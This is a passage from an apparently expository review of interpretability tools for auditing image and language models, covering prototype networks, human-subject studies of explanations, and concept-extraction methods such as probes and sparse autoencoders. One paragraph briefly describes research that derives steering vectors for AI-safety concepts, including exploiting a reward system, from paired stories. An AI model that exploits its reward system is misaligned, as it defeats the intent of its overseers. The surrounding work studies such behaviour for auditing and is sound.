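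A loss of about 20 points still left roughly three in ten photographs vulnerable.

Any loss of performance on unaltered inputs from adversarial training may depend on the method and the data. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) applied a newer form of adversarial training to AudioProtoPNet, which identifies birds by their sounds. The score for how stable its prototypes were under attack rose from 0.27 to 0.65. Performance on unaltered recordings also improved, by up to 10.5% in relative terms across the models tested. The test recordings came from different acoustic conditions than the training recordings, which may explain why robustness to small changes helped. A classifier whose test photographs closely resemble its training photographs might not benefit similarly.

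Khan and colleagues instead limit how much the encoder can magnify a change in the image. If an encoder has a Lipschitz constant L, its latent vector moves at most L times as far as the image does. They prove that if a prediction stays the same under every latent change smaller than ε, it also stays the same under every image change smaller than ε/L. With ε = 2 and L = 50, for example, no image change smaller than 0.04 can alter the prediction.

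The training method adds random noise to the training images and penalizes the encoder when the noise moves the latent vector too far. On handwritten digits, a prototype classifier trained this way kept about 53% accuracy under an attack that reduced the accuracy of unconstrained models to nearly zero. Because the method checks only random samples of noise, it doesn't guarantee that the limit holds everywhere.

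Even a guaranteed limit would only keep nearly identical images close together in latent space. It wouldn't ensure that images that look different to a person, such as a bird's belly and a car headlight, are far apart. A network could satisfy any such limit by giving every image the same latent vector.

The Engram Memory Network uses its prototypes to help reconstruct the input image as well as classify it, which should give them more in common with what a person sees. In *Engram Memory Network*, Kim and Ha (2026) report that its prototypes resembled the input about 17% more closely than those of ProtoPFormer, averaged over five datasets. They also found that when the network was trained on broad categories, its prototypes belonged to the same narrower category as the input about twice as often as ProtoPFormer's. Settings that raised accuracy made the explanations somewhat worse.

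The resemblance scores come from software that approximates human perception, and no people rated the pairs. The scores measure only how similar the displayed images look, so software that displayed the most similar-looking training photograph would score very well even if the photograph had nothing to do with the prediction.

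## What people conclude from prototype explanations

Even when a prototype explanation is accurate, an auditor can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Supporters of prototypes expect this to happen less often than with other explanations. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a paper on models of tabular data, argues that people naturally judge a case by comparing it with a typical one, and that a real example from the model's data is a better basis for comparison than the stereotype they would otherwise imagine. The paper adds that people trust a system more when its explanations fit the ideas they already have. This is a problem for auditing because an explanation can fit those ideas even when the prediction is wrong.

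### Accepting right and wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The studies of prototype networks used bird photographs from CUB and withheld the species names, so people had to rely on the explanations. There were two main tasks:

- In the agreement task, participants saw ten photographs, each with the explanation for one predicted species, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. Half of the predictions were wrong.
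- In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four candidate species and picked the one they thought was correct. Guessing would give 25%.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues included two methods without prototypes. Grad-CAM draws a heatmap for an ordinary network, and BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image. The last column below covers only photographs that the network classified correctly.

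| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

The ProtoPNet in the study classified 79.9% of the CUB test photographs correctly. If the same acceptance rates held for the whole test set, 84% of the predictions that participants accepted would be correct, compared with 70% of those they rejected. The explanations therefore did little to help participants decide which predictions to believe.

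Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Their study had no comparison group without explanations, because people shown only a photograph and an unnamed species would have had nothing to judge. It therefore shows that people accept many wrong predictions when given explanations, but not how many more they accept because of the explanations.

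Examples may help people accept correct predictions more than they help them reject wrong ones. The supplement to *HIVE* reports additional studies in which participants saw three photographs of the predicted species beside each Grad-CAM heatmap. For birds, acceptance of correct predictions rose from 72.4% to 83.2%, while acceptance of wrong ones fell only from 67.2% to 63.2%.

For the distinction task, Kim and colleagues removed ProtoPNet's similarity scores, weights and heatmaps and shuffled the prototypes, so participants had to judge from the pictures alone. The class totals would have revealed the network's answer. For ProtoTree, participants decided only the last two branchings of the tree. In the ProtoPNet task, participants gave the prototypes of the species they chose an average similarity rating of 2.9 out of 4, compared with 2.1 for the others, so they seem to have reasoned as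 the designers of prototype networks intend. They often reached a different answer from the network's because they saw different resemblances.

For ProtoTree, people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). The ProtoPNet result is less clear. Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks and treat a negative value as agreement, apparently because they compared the ratings with the network's ranking, where 1 is the best match. Neither value was statistically significant, but the reported p-values are consistent with a calculation on only ten points, so even a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected. The experiments with compression and invisible noise are better evidence that ProtoPNet's measure of similarity differs from a person's.

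### Prototypes, matches and decisions

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, raise several objections to HIVE. It tested only two part-prototype networks, on one dataset. It relied on rating scales, which are unreliable when people disagree about what the options mean. It used rectangular boxes, which can cover more than the matching region, and it hid the scores the network uses. It also did not test whether each prototype makes sense by itself, although some show only irrelevant background.

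Davoodi and colleagues trained six part-prototype networks on birds, cars and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They replaced the boxes with outlines of the strongest part of each heatmap and admitted only crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test. They then measured three things separately:

- **Prototype:** does the outlined region show a relevant, identifying part of the subject, and nothing else?
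- **Match:** does the region that the network matched in a new photograph show the same thing as the prototype?
- **Decision:** can a person predict the network's answer from its ten highest-scoring prototypes?

For the first two measures, workers compared pairs and could also answer "both" or "none". The percentages combine all three datasets.

| Network | Prototypes judged good | Matches judged similar | Decisions predicted |
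|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

When workers had to choose the better of each pair, they also chose TesNet most often, both for prototypes (73.3%) and for matches (71.9%). For every network, though, people judged fewer than half of the matches to be similar. A network can score much higher on prototypes than on matches. Nearly 90% of ProtoTree's prototypes looked good, but only 35% of its matches did.

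The decision scores are far higher than those in HIVE, mainly because the task was different. Each prototype came with its class number and a confidence value, and the instructions told workers to look at the class numbers. Workers could often find the answer by picking the most frequent number, without comparing any pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the ten prototypes alone produced the same decision as the full network, which was true of just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds. The 96% for ProtoPNet therefore suggests that people can follow the final sum, but the 54.5% in HIVE is a better guide to what they can infer from the pictures.

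A high prototype score is also ambiguous for an auditor, because a network can score well either by relying on the bird or by relying on background that its displayed prototypes leave out. The earlier gull classifier relied on water, so a faithful explanation of it should include a patch of water, but the instructions would have led workers to mark that patch as bad.

Tests that ask people to guess a class from its prototypes have the same weakness. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) asked 15 people to identify which of ten everyday classes a set of prototypes represented. Participants were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree, although they found only 27% of ProtoPNet's individual prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful. In one ProtoTree example, the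 prototypes for "snowmobile" suggest an airplane until the last one, which shows snow. Snow helps a person guess the class, but a network that identifies snowmobiles by the snow around them is using a shortcut.

More recent prototypes are easier to locate in a new image. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people which of four image regions a prototype corresponds to. People chose correctly 69% of the time with DisParQ, which assigns each patch of an image to one learned part, compared with 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, which finds concepts and names them. Guessing would give 25%. The test measures only whether people can locate a match, not whether they can identify the property that produced it. Pardyl and colleagues also warn that visually coherent concepts may still encode spurious correlations.

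### Clinicians

Crowd workers know little about birds, so they may miss errors that an expert would see. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a modified ProtoPNet with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar. The clinicians estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head in each of three rounds, held at least a day apart. They worked first without help, then with the network's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and its explanation.

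The clinicians' mean error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the network's estimate. It fell to 14.3 days when explanations were added, but this further drop was not statistically significant. The network's own mean error was 9.4 days, so clinicians who copied its estimate would have done better than the group did in any round. A lower error here therefore doesn't show that anyone understood the network.

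The effect of explanations also varied widely among clinicians. Six improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6. One of the four wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and that clinician's agreement with the network fell from 97% to 69%. Another clinician's agreement rose from 49% to 98%, and that clinician improved by 7.1 days. Neither clinical experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit. People who afterward called the explanations helpful had tended to improve.

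Nicolson and colleagues also measured reliance, which they define as moving toward the network's estimate. They count reliance as appropriate only if the network was closer to the truth than the clinician's unaided estimate. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 65.8% without explanations to 69.2% with them, again not a significant change. Too little reliance was a bigger problem here than too much, since clinicians in the last round ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one.

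Participants' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but their trust in the network did not change significantly. Some of the added confidence may come from doing the task for the third time.

Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, found a more worrying pattern with Proto-Caps, a network that predicts whether a lung nodule is malignant from attributes that radiologists use, such as the sharpness of its edge. Six radiologists assessed 36 nodules. They saw only the network's prediction for a third of the nodules. For another third they also saw attribute scores, and for the rest they saw the scores and a prototype for each attribute as well. Half of the predictions in each group were wrong.

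The radiologists did best with the full explanation when the network was right but worst with it when the network was wrong, and their confidence in the network tended to rise as they saw more of the explanation. On wrong predictions, they performed about the same with attribute scores alone as with no explanation, which suggests that the prototypes caused the drop.

The evidence is weak, because each format was tested on different nodules and with only six wrong predictions. The radiologists also saw a single flat image instead of a full scan, which may have made them easier to persuade. In ordinary use, where Proto-Caps is right 93% of the time, the benefit on correct predictions could outweigh the harm on wrong ones. But an auditor looks for the network's faults, so the cases in which it misleads people matter more.

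Prototypes are not necessarily more persuasive than other explanations. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and Saria (2024) gave physicians chest X-rays with advice from an AI tool, explained either by boxes on the image or by comparison with typical cases. Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* reports 220 participants, including 132 radiologists. Physicians placed more of what the study calls "simple trust" in advice with boxes than in advice with comparisons, whether or not the advice was correct, and were not always aware that the type of explanation had affected them. The tool was simulated, as the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) notes, so the study measured the effect of the explanation's format, not of any real network's reasoning.

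In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explaining advice with examples made no significant difference to clinicians' trust compared with showing a standard clinical score. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies of various kinds of explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and made it worse in two.

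### What an audit needs to know

Most of these studies measure whether people accept a prediction or make a better decision, but an auditor usually needs to know whether the model had a legitimate reason for its prediction. When the gull classifier is right and its explanation shows the water, a good auditor would accept the label and report the shortcut. In HIVE's agreement task, someone who rejected the prediction because of the water would have made an error.

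A network that uses no shortcut may still confuse two sparrows because their heads look alike. An accurate explanation of that mistake would be convincing, but accepting it would count as an error in HIVE. The 53.6% acceptance rate for wrong predictions therefore doesn't measure how many shortcuts people would miss.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examines a related case, networks that classify using named attributes. Users seemed more likely to reject a correct species prediction when the displayed attributes contained mistakes. This is a drawback in decision support, but noticing a wrong attribute would be a success in an audit. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis with at most two mistakes per photograph, and the effect nearly disappeared when users could correct the attributes.

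Auditors also have to notice what an explanation leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how people react to flawed written reasoning from language models. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, and omissions were the hardest errors for them to detect. Prototype displays also leave out information, such as the compression cue, and nothing in the pictures prompts an auditor to ask about it.

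One study comes closer to an auditor's task because participants had to anticipate failures. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, showed 25 people typical scenes for each action of a simulated racing car. Another 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups then rated how safely the car would drive in 20 situations. The two groups gave similar ratings for ten ordinary scenes, where the car drove safely. In ten scenes with new road types and red obstacles, where the car failed, the group with prototypes rated its safety more accurately, while the other group tended to overestimate it.

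This is evidence that prototypes can help people predict failures, but participants could have done well just by distrusting any scene that didn't resemble the examples, because every unfamiliar scene ended in failure and every familiar one ended safely. Training examples can still help an auditor decide where to look for faults, but they don't establish why a particular fault occurs.

In a direct test, people would examine several networks without knowing which of them use a planted shortcut and which don't. Researchers would count both the shortcuts found and the false alarms. The fair baseline would be what the same people find without explanations, when they can still run the network on edited photographs. A score above random guessing would not justify the extra work of reading explanations.

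### Would trained auditors do better?

Auditors could take far more time than these participants did. The ProtoPNet studies in HIVE lasted 13.6 minutes on average. About eight prototypes per species remained after pruning, so participants had at most ten seconds to rate each pair of patches. Nicolson's clinicians spent an average of 17.2 seconds per image without explanations and 19.6 seconds with them. The clinicians may have become faster with practice, but most probably gave the prototypes only a brief look.

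Expertise has not reliably protected people from being misled. Four of the six radiologists in the Proto-Caps study had more than nine years of experience, and the group still did worse when a wrong prediction came with prototypes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study led by Susanne Gaube in which explained advice significantly improved the performance of physicians who were not radiologists. Radiologists improved only slightly, but their confidence rose. Experts may have less to gain from advice because they already perform well.

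Domain experts may also not know how networks fail. A radiologist can recognize an implausible nodule, but may not know that a heatmap can miss the pixels that raised a score. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists' ability to detect errors varied with the type of explanation. One type let them check individual lesions but not the logic the system used to classify the cancer. Auditors would need training in the limits of the type of explanation they use.

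More reviewers would help only if someone calibrated their judgments. Suppose 25 people independently judge each prediction, with the acceptance rates that HIVE found for ProtoPNet:

| Rule for accepting a prediction | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One person accepts it | 73% | 54% |
| At least 13 of 25 accept it | 99% | 64% |
| At least 16 of 25 accept it | 89% | 20% |

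Taking a simple majority vote among reviewers makes the problem with wrong predictions worse, because most people accept them. A stricter cutoff works much better, but choosing it requires practice cases with known answers. The calculation also assumes that every wrong prediction is equally convincing. If some explanations mislead nearly everyone, adding reviewers will not catch those errors.

The same applies to an auditor who examines many decisions. The auditor may notice a pattern that no single explanation would make obvious, such as water behind every gull, but seeing more explanations won't reveal a cue that the display always omits. Practice with feedback might teach auditors which displays to distrust, but none of the studies above trained people to find shortcuts and then tested them on new models. Experiments in which teams search for planted faults come closer to this.

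## Concepts as directions and concepts as regions

Most image classifiers and language models have no built-in prototypes, but an auditor can still search their latent spaces for concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as "open water" or "formal language".

At each layer, a model turns its input into vectors called activations. Concept extraction methods collect activations from many inputs and summarize them as either directions, along which activations shift as a concept gets stronger, or regions, where activations lie when a concept is present. The choice between them affects which concepts an auditor can find.

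### Finding directions

A direction is a vector w in latent space. The dot product w·x measures how far an activation x extends along w, and the concept counts as present if this number exceeds a threshold.

An auditor can find w by training a linear probe on labeled examples. For water, the auditor records a layer's activations for photographs with and without water, then adjusts w and an offset b until w·x + b is positive for most of the water photographs and negative for most of the others. Researchers obtain a concept activation vector in the same way, usually with random images as the contrast, and keep only w. They then shift activations slightly along w and check whether a class score, such as the one for "gull", rises.

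Difference in means needs no training. It subtracts the average activation of examples without the concept from the average of examples with it. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety. For each concept, language models wrote 1,000 pairs of stories, with one story expressing the concept and the other an opposite, such as pursuing a goal sincerely and exploiting the reward system. The stories in each pair share a setup, language and genre, so the subtraction largely cancels the effects of all three.

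A concept's direction depends partly on the opposite chosen for it. Contrasting honesty with lying would give a different vector from contrasting it with tactful silence. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore define each concept by a pair of opposites rather than a single label.

A vector can detect its concept well before its direction is reliable. With eight stories on each side, the vectors already separated new stories fairly well, with a median area under the ROC curve between 0.81 and 0.93. But two vectors for the same concept, computed from different sets of eight stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, or more than 60 degrees apart. With 128 stories, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. Random variation between stories can explain this increase, because using 16 times as many stories divides the squared length of the noise by 16, which alone would raise a cosine of 0.43 to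 about 0.92. An auditor who plans to edit a model along a direction should therefore check that a second sample of stories gives the same direction.

Adding the finished vectors to a model's activations also pushed its answers toward the concept. The best settings averaged between 1.18 and 1.27 for three language models, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. This is evidence that the directions affect behavior as well as correlate with it.

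All of these methods require someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units:

z = g(Wx + b), rebuilt activation = Dz + c

Each row of W is the direction that determines when a unit is active, and each column of D is the vector that the unit adds to the reconstruction. The function g keeps most units at zero. It sets negative values to zero in a ReLU SAE, sets values below a learned threshold to zero in a JumpReLU SAE, and keeps only the k largest values in a TopK SAE. Training balances the reconstruction error against the number of active units.

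A person or a language model has to name each unit by examining the inputs that activate it. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on DINOv2, an image model, and found one unit active on the shadows of dogs and another active on barbers but not their customers.

### Finding regions

The oldest distance-based method is k-means. It places k centers in latent space, assigns each activation to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its assigned activations, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. ACE, a method for image classifiers, cuts up photographs of one class, computes an activation for each piece, clusters the activations with k-means, and treats each cluster as a candidate concept, such as wheels or grass.

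Fel and colleagues describe ACE and SAEs with one formula: both approximate each activation as a weighted sum of stored vectors. ACE uses k-means, which sets one weight to 1 and the rest to 0, while an SAE can give several vectors positive weights of any size. A k-means code therefore can't represent how strongly a concept is present, or that an input contains two concepts at once.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, designed an autoencoder called SpaDE whose units respond to closeness. Each unit has a prototype, which is a learned point in latent space, not a copy of a training example. SpaDE computes the squared distance from the activation to every prototype and converts these distances into unit activations that add up to 1:

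unit activation = max(0, 1/m + λ(average squared distance − own squared distance))

Here m is the number of active units, the average covers only those units, and λ controls how strongly closer prototypes suppress the others. The table shows the result for three prototypes.

| Squared distances to A, B and C | λ | Activations of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 2 | 1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 2 | 10 | 1, 0, 0 |
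| 100.1, 100.3, 102 | 1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |

The bottom row gives the same result as the top row, although the input is far from every prototype. SpaDE's activations depend on how close the input is to each prototype relative to the others, and at least one unit is active for every input. An auditor who wants to know whether an input resembles any of the prototypes has to look at the distances themselves.

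### Half-spaces and balls

A threshold on a projection marks a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions). A threshold on the distance from a point p marks a ball centered at p (a disk in two dimensions). Each shape fits some concepts but not others.

Suppose activations have two coordinates. Those with the concept lie within 0.5 of the origin, and all others lie on a ring of radius 2.

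| Activation | Concept present | Projection onto (1, 0) | Squared distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | Yes | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| (−0.4, 0.2) | Yes | −0.4 | 0.20 |
| (2, 0) | No | 2 | 4 |
| (−2, 0) | No | −2 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | No | 0 | 4 |

A threshold of 1 on the squared distance separates the two groups perfectly, but no threshold along a single direction can. The projection of the origin is always the average of the projections of two opposite points on the ring, so at least one of those points scores at least as high as the origin. Any half-plane that contains the whole central disk also contains at least 58% of the ring. If both groups are evenly spread, difference in means gives no direction at all, because both means lie at the origin.

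Now suppose the horizontal coordinate measures how formal a text is, and the vertical coordinate measures something unrelated. The concept "formal" is present whenever the horizontal coordinate exceeds 1, with no upper limit. The half-plane to the right of 1 matches the concept exactly. Any disk ends somewhere on the right, so it leaves out sufficiently formal texts.

Even for moderately formal texts, the disk has to be large. Consider a disk centered on the horizontal axis that includes the points (1, 3) and (1, −3) but not the origin. Its center must lie more than 5 units to the right of the origin. If the vertical coordinate ranges from −10 to 10 instead, the center must lie more than 50 units away. As the disk grows, its edge flattens and the disk approaches a half-plane.

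A method that looks for compact groups would probably divide this concept into several, such as "slightly formal", "formal" and "very formal". Its output would not show that these are degrees of one property.

Real models seem to contain both kinds of structure. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models represent truth along a single direction but arrange the days of the week in a circle.

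### Where the two coincide

As in prototype networks that use cosine similarity, distance and projection rank inputs identically when x and p both have length 1:

||x − p||² = 2 − 2x·p

A projection above 0.8 is then the same condition as a squared distance below 0.4. The rankings also agree whenever all activations have the same length, even if p has a different length. However, rescaling activations to equal length discards their original lengths. In the ring example, this would move the central group onto the same circle as everything else, and neither method could then find the concept.

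Directions also appear when an input is assigned to the nearer of two centers, p and q. The input belongs to p if ||x − p||² is smaller than ||x − q||². Both expressions contain ||x||², which cancels and leaves a linear condition:

(p − q)·x > (||p||² − ||q||²) / 2

The boundary is flat, and the vector p − q is perpendicular to it. If p and q are the averages of examples with and without a concept, p − q is the difference in means. For p = (3, 1) and q = (1, 1), the rule becomes 2x₁ > 4, so the boundary is the vertical line where x₁, the horizontal coordinate, equals 2.

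With more centers, each center's region is an intersection of half-spaces. In the ring example, placing one center at the origin and six evenly spaced around the ring gives the central concept a hexagonal region whose sides are 1 unit from the origin. Together, the six half-planes enclose the concept, which no single direction can do.

The connection extends to SAEs. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, proved that a TopK SAE chooses its active units by a weighted distance. If unit i has encoder direction w and offset b, then

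||x − w||² − (||w||² + 2b) = ||x||² − 2(w·x + b)

The term ||x||² is the same for every unit, so the units with the largest w·x + b also have the smallest weighted distance. Budd and colleagues describe SAEs as a generalization of k-means. An SAE can measure how far an activation extends along each active unit's direction, while k-means identifies only the nearest center. In a small test with three clusters, a TopK SAE consistently reconstructed the data more accurately than k-means.

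SpaDE also has a linear form. When only two units are active, with prototypes p and q, the activation of the unit for p is 1/2 + (λ/2)(||x − q||² − ||x − p||²). Again ||x||² cancels, so the activation changes linearly along p − q. Hindupur and colleagues prove that SpaDE is always equivalent to a ReLU SAE whose directions and offsets change with the set of active units.

Whether a unit computes a distance can be a matter of interpretation. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) treats the output of an ordinary ReLU unit as a distance from the half-space where that output is zero. On this reading, an output of zero means a perfect match. An auditor therefore can't infer what a method's units represent from its name, and has to check which inputs activate them.

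### SpaDE on concepts that a half-space cannot isolate

Hindupur and colleagues tested four autoencoders on six equal-sized clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin. The clusters alternate between distances of 1 and 3 from the origin. A line can separate any far cluster from all the others, but not a near one, because the near clusters lie inside the triangle that the far ones form.

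They measured how well a single unit matched each cluster using the F1 score, which is 1 if the unit is active on every point of the cluster and on no other points. The best ReLU and JumpReLU units scored 1 on a far cluster but never more than 0.5 on a near one. TopK units had mediocre average scores on both. SpaDE's best units scored 1 on both.

A unit scores 0.5 if it is active on a near cluster and on both of the far clusters beside it. A better-placed line could leave out one of the far clusters, which would raise the score to about 0.67. So part of the ReLU result seems to come from training, and the rest from the shape of the half-space.

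This test is easier than the ring example because each near cluster has its own direction. A threshold on the projection onto that direction fails because the neighboring clusters are three times as far from the origin. Even at 60 degrees to the side, they project to 1.5, compared with 1 for the near cluster. A threshold on the cosine would separate all six clusters because it ignores length. The result is evidence against thresholding projections, but it doesn't show that distances are necessary.

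Another test used clusters of different complexity, ranging from 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, because it uses the same number of units for every input. SpaDE used more units for more complex clusters, and with one setting the number of active units almost equaled the number of dimensions.

SpaDE also did well on real activations. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, its best units matched parts of speech with an F1 score of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU units scored lower. In DINOv2, its best units matched ten classes of photographs more closely than those of the other autoencoders, with perfect scores on four classes, including gas pumps and French horns.

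These tests favor SpaDE in one respect, because Hindupur and colleagues used mutually exclusive concepts, such as noun and verb, which suit a method whose unit activations must sum to 1. Most photographs contain several concepts. SpaDE can activate several units for them, but strengthening one weakens the others. It can also divide concepts too finely, as it did with one of the six clusters in the plane. Even a perfect match with a label doesn't show that the model uses the concept in its decisions.

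The usual comparison of SAEs, which plots reconstruction error against the number of active units, would not have revealed these differences. All four autoencoders had similar reconstruction errors in the plane. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) consider this comparison insufficient for judging how well a method finds concepts.

### Anchoring directions to the data

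Training the same SAE twice can give different concepts. Fel and colleagues measured this by pairing the units of two runs so that their vectors match as closely as possible, then averaging the pairs' cosine similarities. The average was 0.54 for a TopK SAE trained on DINOv2. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close match in another run, where the nearest vector had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

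Fel and colleagues interpret an average near 0.5 as a sign that roughly half the concepts survive and the rest are new. The average alone doesn't establish this, because turning every vector by about 57 degrees would produce the same average. Either way, an auditor who reports that a model contains a certain concept might not find it again after retraining the SAE.

More careful training may not solve the problem. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that different sets of concepts can explain the same data equally well. In the paper's example, the only observable values are u and v, which are equally common. In one explanation, each value corresponds to its own concept. In another, u always indicates concept a, while v indicates a half the time and b the other half. A method therefore needs assumptions beyond the observations to reach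 a unique answer.

Archetypal SAEs add one such assumption, that every concept vector is a weighted average of real activations. This keeps the columns of D, the vectors used for reconstruction, within the range of the data. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 k-means centers. A relaxed version lets each vector move a short distance from its average.

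| On DINOv2 | TopK SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Stability across runs (1 is identical) | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Variation in the activations explained | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Distance of concept vectors from real data (lower is closer) | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Stability improved greatly with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Some of the gain may come from initialization. In the published code outline, each concept vector starts at one of the k-means centers, so runs with the same centers have the same starting point. A stable method can also produce the same error in every run.

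Fel and colleagues therefore also tested whether the methods recover known concepts. They made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and measured how accurately a single unit could detect each object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 95% for the archetypal SAE, 81% for the TopK SAE and 77% for k-means. Each dataset had 9 to 20 kinds of object, so always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time. K-means may therefore have detected little, which is understandable because it assigns each collage to only one center.

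The archetypal constraint resembles projection in ProtoPNet, which also ties learned vectors to real data. But ProtoPNet's projection copies one training patch that the auditor can inspect, while an archetypal vector may blend many activations and match no single image. The units in an archetypal ReLU SAE still activate according to how far an input extends along a direction, so it would have the same difficulty with the ring example as an ordinary ReLU SAE.

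### Reading single neurons

An auditor may not need to learn new directions if the model's own neurons are interpretable. A neuron here is one hidden unit in a block that processes each position separately. It projects the block's input onto fixed directions and, depending on the result, adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's activations. Many researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One 2023 project found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

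In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this impression is largely wrong. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2% to 4%. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to gradual growth during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". He presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

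Research at Anthropic the following month supports a similar conclusion with a different measurement. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

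Another reason to use SAEs was that they describe each activation with only a few units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are just as sparse. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also call neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

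A model that uses only a small share of its neurons for each token can still use a great many. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token if the prediction loss may rise by at most 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Even if most neurons have one job, an auditor might understand each of them and still be unable to read all those that contribute to one prediction. Shone and Dunlap have also tried neurons in audits, where selecting a few relevant ones reduces this problem.

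The neuron findings also don't show whether concepts are directions or regions. They concern language models, and a readable neuron may be only one of several that represent a concept. If a concept forms a cluster surrounded by other clusters, several neurons could mark its borders without any one of them representing the concept.

### What each method would miss

Every extraction method works under certain conditions, and an auditor can't tell from its output alone whether a model meets them.

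| Method | Works best if | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, concept activation vector | The auditor has labeled examples that a flat boundary separates | Shortcuts that nobody suspected |
| Difference in means | The concept has a clear opposite with a different average | Concepts that change the spread of activations but not their average |
| ReLU or JumpReLU SAE | A flat boundary separates the concept from all others | Concepts enclosed by others |
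| TopK SAE | Concepts differ in angle and need similar numbers of units | Details of concepts that need more than k units |
| k-means, ACE | Each input or image piece contains one concept | Overlapping concepts and differences in strength |
| SpaDE | Concepts lie far apart | Small changes shared by many groups |
| Archetypal SAE | Concept vectors are averages of real activations | Concepts that never occur without another one |
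| Single neurons | The model represents the concept in a few neurons | Concepts spread across many neurons |

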